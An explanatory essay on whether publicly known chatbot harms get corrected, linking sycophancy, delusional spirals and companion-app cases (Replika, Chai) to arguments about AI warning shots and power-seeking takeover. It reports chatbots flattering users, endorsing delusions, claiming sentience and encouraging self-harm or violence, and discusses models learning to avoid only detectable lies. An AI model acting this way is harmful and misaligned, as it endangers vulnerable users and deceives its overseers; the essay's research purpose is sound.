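# Chatbot harms that continued after they were publicly known, as evidence about whether AI failures get corrected

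## The expectation that AI failures will be corrected, and what would count against it

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether anyone will fix a harmful behavior once it becomes public. Many people who think the dangers are manageable assume that someone will. They reason that bad press drives away customers, that courts and regulators can step in, and that engineers can retrain a model or take it off the market. On this view, early failures are even useful, because developers learn from them before AI systems grow more powerful.

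Reported harms to chatbot users provide a test of this assumption. Journalists, relatives and doctors have described harm to users of both general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and *companion apps*, products whose main purpose is an ongoing social or romantic relationship with a chatbot character. Some users developed *emotional dependence*, an attachment strong enough to displace other relationships or to cause distress when access changes. Some confided suicidal thoughts and got replies that, their families say, made things worse. Other cases involved *delusion reinforcement*, in which the chatbot treated a user's false and fixed belief as true or elaborated on it. A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which the user's and the chatbot's statements strengthen a false belief in turn. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense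 of truth or the user's interests, underlies many of these accounts.

Reports of chatbot harms kept coming for months after the first ones. Whether that is evidence about more dangerous failures depends on what people expect to happen after an AI system fails.

### Where correction enters the argument for catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made correction a specific part of a larger argument. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to foresee what they would gain from power over people. Since power helps with almost any goal, a *misaligned* system, one that behaves in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives, could have a reason to seek it. The argument covers the period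 up to 2070 and has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The short labels for the premises come from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, who disputes the usual case for the third and fourth premises.

1. *Possibility.* It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
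3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. *Power-seeking.* Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
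6. *Catastrophe.* That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the whole chain at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent a year later.

Correction comes in at the fifth premise. A person could accept the first four and still expect things to turn out well, because people would see the early power-seeking and stop it. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022, Carlsmith called this "one place in which we might get our act together" and said that people might notice the problem, address it, and introduce new regulations and security guarantees before it got out of control.

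In his report, correction means that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting that power. This can be easy, as when a laboratory sees that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down, or very hard, as when a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The chatbot cases need a wider definition, because no one thinks a flattering chatbot is seeking power. Here, *correction* means noticing that an AI system behaves in an unintended, harmful way and stopping that behavior by changing, restricting or withdrawing the system. A change that reduces the harmful behavior, or removes it for only some users or products, is a *partial correction*.

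### Why early failures might be enough

Carlsmith points out that weaker systems are easier to correct than stronger ones, and also more likely to misbehave where people can see it, because they are worse at predicting what people will detect. So he expects *warning shots*, which are early, limited AI failures that give evidence of a more serious problem while there is still time to act. His examples are early AI agents that lie to people, break out of contained environments or get hold of resources without permission. He does not count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as warnings of the most worrying kinds of behavior, which require a system with some understanding of its own situation. Chatbots that flatter their users are more like GPT-3 than like an escaped agent. They are relevant to this question mainly because of how people responded to them.

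*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts that early writing on AI safety often assumed a quick passage from "seems fine" to "we lose", perhaps without any warnings. That assumption now looks weaker, and gradual progress would strengthen the case for expecting failures to be corrected. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that under gradual progress people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and that they "presumably or hopefully" would not go on building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith also credits Garfinkel with the point that some decisions, such as a product recall, take very little time. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) expected correction to be a lot easier than Carlsmith supposes, because rival institutions and other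 AI systems would hold a misbehaving system in check.

AI companies have based a policy on a similar hope. OpenAI calls this policy "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from each. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company described the path to human-level AI as a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system." Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, objected because he thought the post tipped OpenAI toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

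Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are similarly optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*, but their view allows for slower correction. They expect AI to behave much as earlier technologies did, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In Derek Thompson's summary of their view, technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulations catch up. A delay of months or even years would not surprise someone who holds this view. It would trouble them only if regulations never caught up, or if some AI failures left no time to catch up.

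AI failures are sometimes corrected quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model that works on long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model on these tests also led to safer behavior once it was back in use. This is the company's account of its own success, and the circumstances were favorable because the people who saw the failures worked for the organization that could stop them, and few outsiders had come to rely on the model.

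Carlsmith's other reason for hope is the *corrective feedback loop*, in which the wider response to a failure makes later failures less likely. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, governments might sign agreements, and engineers might adopt new safety standards. Societies have shown restraint before in cases where a simple look at incentives would not have predicted it. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though Carlsmith thinks that reduction may have done more harm than good. Nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have guessed in 1950, and societies have mostly refrained from cloning humans.

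### Why they might not be

Carlsmith nevertheless calls it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, and he gives three reasons.

More attention to a problem may not produce a solution if the problem is hard, and some fixes are "band-aids" that change the behavior people have observed but leave its source in place. In his example, trainers penalize a system for lying, and it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

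His second reason is that warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not they become safer. A more capable system can better predict what people want to see and which misbehavior they would catch. Developers could then see fewer warnings and conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that a lack of intelligence had caused them.

The third reason is that some developers will press on with systems they know to be unsafe, because they think the risk is small or because they will accept it for profit, power or a lead over competitors. This pressures more careful rivals to do the same. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. He grants that the comparison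 is imperfect, since harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. In the 2022 talk he said his best guess was that people would be "quite aware" of the danger and would carry on anyway.

Feedback loops can fail for related reasons. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, there is little time to gain experience or write rules. If safe methods cost more or yield weaker systems, careful developers fall behind. And a system with long-term goals may behave well for years after release, leaving no incident to prompt a correction.

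Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, drew a more pessimistic lesson from COVID-19. He argued that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more transmissible or dangerous) after a pandemic that killed millions, they would be unlikely to coordinate on AI, where much more money is at stake. Commenters replied with cases in which governments did act forcefully, including the Year 2000 computer bug, the September 11 attacks and asteroid tracking. One commenter suggested that government action depends on how concentrated in time the harm is, whether it could reach the decision-makers themselves, and whether a response is ready. These factors seem a better guide than the examples on either side, and they are close to what the chatbot cases can test. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*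 (2025) still lists how a warning shot can lead to useful changes as an open question, and proposes historical case studies to investigate it.

### The stages of correction

Correction has several steps, and it can stall at any of them.

The first step is *awareness*, when somebody outside the affected household or inside the company learns of the harm. AI has no counterpart to the official system for investigating air crashes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting practices, which make it hard to compare incidents. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories, so they tend to miss harm that reporters have not yet found surprising enough to cover.

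*Attribution* means connecting the harm with the AI system. The Observer reported the case of Jim, whom doctors detained in a psychiatric facility in April 2025 after a long period of chatbot use. His doctors now believe the chatbot use caused a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone else to make that connection, though Jim had suspected the chatbot and tried to say so. Attribution also involves judging what a failure is evidence of, as with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and became notorious in 2023 for erratic conversations. In a comment quoted beneath *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same failure is a warning or a minor bug that is easy to patch.

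At the *decision* stage, someone with the power to act chooses whether to do so. *From Incidents to Insights* (Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable company to blame did not make a substantial response more likely. It also found tentative signs that the response depends on who is harmed. Microsoft responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organization. These few cases come from a database that researchers who study it call unrepresentative, so they suggest a pattern but don't establish it.

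A company can also deny the problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 incident entries. Only about 1 percent of the labels it assigned were for denial or avoidance. They think the true share is higher, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent or delays. In their analysis, denial not only protects a company's reputation but also prolongs the harm by withholding information that regulators and courts need.

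The *remedy* is the change itself, which can range from giving the model new instructions to withdrawing the product. *Verification* means checking that the remedy worked, and it is the step most often missing from the public record. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that their data cannot show whether a company carried out a reported response or whether the response helped. Richards and colleagues found only five official and proactive statements among the reports that the database had tagged as responses. In all five, the company promised to learn from the failure but did not explain what it had learned or what it would do differently.

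Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT, which Popchanovska and colleagues trace in detail, shows how quickly the steps can follow one another. A data breach had exposed users' conversations and payment information, leaving little doubt about what had happened or whose system was involved. The Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and to report on its measures within 20 days. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy, remedied several of the violations and restored the service that spring, though it said it believed it had complied with the law. The authority continued its investigation after the service resumed.

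The *correction lag* is the time between a stated date of awareness and a stated remedy. It depends a good deal on which date of awareness is used, because an internal warning, a first newspaper article and a lawsuit may be many months apart. It also depends on what counts as a remedy. A company may withdraw a faulty update within days, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, while a milder form of the behavior continues.

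### Three kinds of persistence

"The harm continued" can describe quite different situations.

The same model may stay in use even though the company could withdraw or restrict it. The explanation must then lie in what the company knows, its priorities, or its doubts about the cause.

A version of the behavior may return in a successor model even though the company has acted, perhaps in good faith. This points to a technical difficulty, or to training methods that keep producing the behavior. Carlsmith's remark about band-aids describes this situation.

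The behavior may also continue at other firms. One company's correction doesn't help users of another company's product unless news of the failure, a law or a shared standard leads the other company to make the correction too. This kind of persistence is evidence about feedback loops, but it is weak evidence about how well any single company responds to its own failures.

The three can occur together. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of each. Most of the press reports it collects appeared after OpenAI's first fixes in April 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares found that the newer ChatGPT still flattered users that August. They also describe Allan Brooks, who escaped a delusion encouraged by one chatbot partly because he consulted another. When *New York Times* journalists tested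 the second chatbot, it began to behave the same way.

### The argument from the chatbot cases

Put as an objection to the expectation that people will correct AI failures, the chatbot record yields this argument:

1. The harms were publicly known.
2. A remedy was available.
3. The harms continued for months all the same.
4. The causes of the delay would also operate in more dangerous cases.
5. So correction is not reliable, and plans for more dangerous AI systems should not count on it.

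Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The first needs dated press reports, warnings or complaints. A lawsuit can show that a company had heard an allegation by a certain day, though not that the allegation is true. The third needs the dates of the conversations themselves, or of tests on the model then in use, because an article published in June may describe conversations from March.

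The second premise separates this argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's. They hold that AI companies tried hard to stop the behavior and failed, which they take as a sign that developers cannot reliably control what they train. They also expect the companies to suppress most of the behavior eventually, with patches that leave the underlying cause in place. The argument above instead supposes that companies could have done more, if only by restricting or withdrawing a product. The same months of delay cannot fully support both arguments. To the extent that no remedy existed, the delay illustrates Carlsmith's first reason for doubt, that recognizing a problem does not solve it. To the extent that one did exist, it illustrates his third, that some people press on regardless.

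The fourth premise extends the argument from chatbots to worse harms, and it rests on three proposed causes of delay. The first is profit. Developers train chatbots with a *reward signal*, a score that makes highly scored kinds of response more likely, and they choose between versions with *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different users and compare how those users behave. If users rate flattery highly, or return more often to a version that flatters them, the harmful behavior will count as a success in the company's own figures. The second cause is *diffuse harm*, which is spread so thinly over many users that no single observer sees the pattern. The third is *contested harm*, where informed parties dispute the harm's cause, extent or wrongness. None or all of these causes might apply to an AI system that stole money or attacked a power grid, and the fourth premise depends on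 whether they would.

The conclusion is only that no one can rely on companies to correct their failures in time when a delay of months would be too long. This is consistent with companies often correcting their failures, sometimes within days.

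## How long conversations with a chatbot come to reinforce delusion, dependence and suicidal thinking

Whether developers could fix a harm depended on its cause. If a chatbot gave dangerous answers to one kind of question, engineers could retrain it on those questions and check the result. But in the cases researchers have examined most closely, the harm built up over hundreds or thousands of messages. The developers' training methods, the model's use of earlier messages, the product's memory and the user all contributed.

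### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward signal. If people pick agreeable replies a little more often than replies that correct the user, the reward signal will favor agreement.

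Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each reply the model could already give by a weight proportional to *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how hard the developers optimize. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Under light optimization, this happens when agreeing replies have a higher average score. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can be enough, even if correcting replies score better on average. The effect is close to zero if the original model almost always corrects the error, because training then has little agreement to amplify.

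People's preference for agreeable replies seems to be weaker than often supposed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded comparisons from three public datasets. In the dataset with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. But the datasets differed sharply on invalid claims about morality and personal relationships. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable reply to such claims by 23.4 percentage points, while a dataset built to capture diverse values showed a slight preference for the less agreeable one.

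Some developers use another AI model as the judge, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small model on 20 such qualities, one at a time. It wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time when the rules emphasized the quality and 36.9 percent when they emphasized its opposite, and the gap grew during training. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in commercial training.

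Even modest sycophancy could reinforce false beliefs over a long conversation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The more sycophantic the simulated chatbot, the more often these users became over 99 percent sure of something false. The simulation suggests that even people who reason well could spiral into delusion, though real people are not ideal reasoners.

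### What the model takes from the conversation

Each time a chatbot answers, the model processes the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its input, and produces a continuation. The input includes the developer's hidden instructions, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who came to believe they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. That comparison was then part of the text the model was continuing, and a reply calling the invention nonsense would have fitted poorly with it.

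As a conversation gets longer, the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of the input. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found that models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions lose influence as other text accumulates.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested the effect of context directly by having models continue progressively longer stretches of 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Longer stretches substantially increased delusion-linked behavior, even though a different model had written the earlier chatbot replies. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can continue a delusion from the preceding text, however it behaves at the start of a conversation.

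The subject of a long conversation seems to matter, not just its length. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long run of mathematics, science and coding questions before a test message, wrongful agreement fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while conversations with personal content raised it by roughly 2 points. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three openly available models moved from its usual pattern as a helpful assistant, over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to that pattern when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious, which are also common settings for dependence and delusion.

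### Memory between sessions

The effects of a long conversation can carry over into a new one, because many chatbots save details about a user and add them to later conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested five models on requests for personal advice, with and without context from those conversations. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1, though Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations themselves.

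Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but more consistent effect with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, made all 14 models they tested wrongly agree more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Users also manually carry themes from one conversation to the next. One of Moore and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Others devised coded phrases to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

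### What 19 users' chat logs show

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and from relatives of such people. Some responded to a survey run from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The 19 usable logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Most chats were with GPT-4o and about 12 percent were with its successor, GPT-5, though the researchers could not identify the model for nine participants.

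The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a message needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, but codes concerning self-harm and violence required at least a 9.

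To check Gemini's work, the researchers had three people label each of 560 messages, 20 for each code. Gemini matched the majority 77.9 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.566. The human judges agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure. Gemini's errors were mostly false alarms. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, it found a match in 49, while the human majority found one in only 25. The study's percentages are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though Gemini was much more reliable on some codes than on others. People confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that it had marked as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 that it had marked as ascribing grand significance to the user.

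Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages. The figure is more than 70 percent in their chart, which averages across participants, and in their online summary. Both figures need care because the category includes summarizing what the user has just said, which any good listener does. On a narrower measure, the chatbots endorsed a delusion in about 29 percent of their messages, compared with about 15 percent for the users.

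### Affection, sentience and the length of conversations

All 19 users in the study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Fifteen users expressed romantic interest in it more than four times.

Conversations tended to continue for longer after messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience. Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative position in a conversation and estimated how much of the conversation was still to come. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the remainder was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the remainder was more than 50 percent longer. The logs don't show whether affection kept people talking or people who were already absorbed were more likely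 to turn to romance.

The chatbots usually did not calm these conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than average across all the logs to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These ratios partly reflect how common romantic messages are in romantic conversations. Still, a chatbot that returns a declaration of love and implies that it has feelings gives the user a reason to come back and to fear losing it. Several participants worried that the developer would erase "their" chatbot, and after reading the logs, the researchers thought this fear fed delusions about AI companies.

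### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent, then looked at how the chatbot responded over the next three messages.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 percent of cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, but the chart and the online summary both give 33.3.) One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then,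 if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. He appears to be the participant who, according to the researchers' summaries of the logs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The percentages are much less certain than the individual cases. Only three users sent more than four suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four violent ones, so a couple of people could account for most of the result. The researchers also checked every relevant user message but not every reply. In the validation sample, people agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten replies it had marked as facilitating violence, and on three of ten for self-harm, so the true rate of encouragement could be well below a third.

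The study can describe what bad cases look like, but it can't show how common they are or whether a chatbot caused any particular delusion. The participants came forward because they or their relatives believed chatbots had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The researchers also had no medical records and no comparison group of ordinary users.

### Who keeps the delusion going

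*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot merely echoes a delusion that the user brings to it fully formed, or whether the user and the chatbot influence each other. It used almost the same data as the first study, again from 19 people, so it extends that study but does not independently confirm it.

They labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and then asked how well earlier messages predicted later ones. In their model, every delusional message gives a push along two pathways, one to the other party's later messages and one to the same party's own. The push fades with each turn, but a new one can arrive before the last has gone, so the effects add up. For the chatbot's next message, the model can be written as:

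log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + *β*₁ × (accumulated push from the user) + *β*₂ × (accumulated push from the chatbot's own messages)

Log-odds express probability on a scale where adding 0.69 doubles the odds. A matching equation covers the user's next message. The researchers estimated the strength (*β*) of each pathway and how quickly its effect fades.

| Pathway | Strength (*β*) | Turns until half the effect is gone | Average influence (log-odds) | Messages with odds raised at least 7.4 times |
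|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to chatbot's own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 25.8% |

A delusional message from the user had by far the largest immediate effect on the chatbot, but less than a quarter of that effect remained one turn later. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a smaller immediate effect on what it said next, but about three quarters of that effect remained after one turn. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's influence on itself was therefore the strongest. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

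They also refitted the model without any influence from chatbot to user, and it predicted the messages significantly worse. With some 390,000 messages, though, even a small influence would be statistically significant. The effect sizes in the table are more informative, and they suggest that the chatbots affected users about as much as the users' own earlier statements did.

All of this evidence rests on the timing of messages, because an experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical. If a conversation stays on an imaginary branch of physics for fifty messages, the chatbot's early endorsements will predict its later ones whether or not they caused them. *The Assistant Axis* gives some reason for caution, because it found that a model's internal state depended mostly on the user's latest message and not on the model's earlier state. But that study measured internal activity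 in short, simulated conversations, and the user's latest message is itself partly a response to what the chatbot has said. In the *DelusionEval* experiment, changing the earlier text changed the replies, which makes a feedback loop more plausible.

If a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A developer could train a model to disagree with users more readily, and it might still go along with a delusion it had endorsed earlier in the conversation.

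### Why safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and had introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

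A safeguard would be more likely to fail at some point in a longer conversation even if the risk per reply stayed the same. If it fails once in a thousand replies, and each failure is independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent over ten replies and about 63 percent over a thousand. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that failures are not independent, because one bad reply makes the next more likely.

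The danger is also hard to recognize one message at a time. Cheng, Kang and Jiang (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, argue that developers can easily filter out obviously unsafe words, and that the greater risk comes from a model gradually overstepping its limits as it tries to be comforting. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a person losing touch with reality. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they can drive around the clock because they are invincible. ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

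Warning signs may be spread across separate conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. In a 2026 post about recognizing such signs, the company still called risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge."

### Testing a correction

A company can only tell whether it has fixed one of these failures by reproducing the conditions that lead to it. The simplest test is to send a model a single worrying message and grade the reply. A model could pass this test every time and still respond badly to a user who sends the same message after three weeks of conversation. The company might then report in good faith that it had corrected the problem.

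SpiralBench, a longer test that Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, has one model play a user for 20 turns while another grades the chatbot's replies for pushback, escalation, delusion reinforcement and other behaviors. Twenty turns are far better than a single prompt, but still few compared with a conversation of 5,067 messages. Such tests are also usually run through a programming interface, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that testers almost never use the apps in which people talk to chatbots. A test that leaves out the app's memory would miss the increase in agreement that Jain and colleagues measured.

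Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after giving a bad reply, which is a different ability from avoiding the first one. They suggest replaying real delusional conversations, as *DelusionEval* does. Safeguards could also track the whole conversation. In experiments reported in *AI Psychosis* (2026), adjusting a chatbot's replies according to a running score of the user's delusional language substantially reduced the escalation. OpenAI said in 2026 that it was developing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

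## Companion apps: Replika, Chai, Character.AI and Meta's chatbot characters

Training a model to respond well in the thousandth message of a conversation is difficult, and in 2026 OpenAI still called part of that problem a long-term challenge. But a company can stop offering long, intimate conversations to the people most likely to be harmed by them without any advance in training methods, so it can't easily attribute a delay in doing so to technical limits.

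Companion apps are a good place to look for whether AI failures get corrected, because they sell long, intimate conversations. Replika, Chai and Character.AI let people befriend or romance a chatbot with a personality. Meta offers similar "AI characters" on its social networks, alongside its general assistant, Meta AI. Reporters, regulators or bereaved families exposed problems with all four between 2023 and 2025.

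### Replika

Luka, an American company, runs Replika, an app in which each user creates a virtual companion to act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, Replika was using an OpenAI language model, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to worry about Replika's users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

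Replika use grew rapidly during the pandemic, and many people were falling in love with their companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. Krueger and others at OpenAI thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked.

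The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Krueger and a former colleague, Steven Adler, gave these accounts from memory five years later, but under their own names.

OpenAI therefore acted fairly quickly, moving from concern in 2020 to a new policy in 2021. The policy kept OpenAI's models out of erotic companion apps, but it didn't help people who already depended on Replika, which kept operating without OpenAI.

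On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered a block on the app. It found that Luka had no means of checking users' ages, either when they signed up or later, even though the company said it excluded minors. It also found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and that its privacy policy was inadequate.

Replika's chatbot had been sending sexual messages to some users even after they said they weren't interested, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). Replika began to limit erotic roleplay, and some users who had grown to depend on it went through mental health crises. The company later restored the feature for some of them.

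Unwanted sexual messages are a harm, but erotic roleplay that an adult has asked for may not be, so the company did not simply abandon a correction. Still, the episode shows that waiting makes correction harder. OpenAI's staff had seen in 2020 that even a price change could distress Replika's users. By 2023 some of those users had presumably had years to grow more attached, and removing the feature caused a harm of its own.

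The Garante fined Luka €5 million on April 10, 2025, and announced the fine on May 19. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, the provisions Luka broke range from the requirement to have a lawful basis for using data to the duty to design a service with data protection in mind. Luka had introduced an age check by then, but the Garante's technical staff found it still deficient in several respects. The Garante ordered Luka to comply and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the underlying model. Luka challenged the decision in court, and the Garante described the challenge as pending.

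More than 26 months after the block, Luka had only partly corrected one of the simplest problems the Garante had identified. The Garante's findings concern data protection, and it did not have to prove that Replika had hurt anyone, which is probably one reason it could act two years before most of the press coverage of chatbot harms.

### Chai

Chai Research's app offers chatbot characters, such as a "possessive girlfriend", and lets users create their own. In late March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man it called Pierre had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai character named Eliza. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from his family and friends. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs.

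The logs resemble the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues later documented. In The Markup's (2023) summary, Pierre came to believe that Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis, and he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. The chatbot encouraged him. According to Vice, it also told him that his wife and children were dead, and that it felt he loved it more than his wife.

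Pierre's widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. The Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, in a report held in the AI Incident Database, noted that he had a history of psychological difficulties. Both could be true. The logs can't show how much the chatbot contributed to his death, but they do show that it failed badly with a suicidal user.

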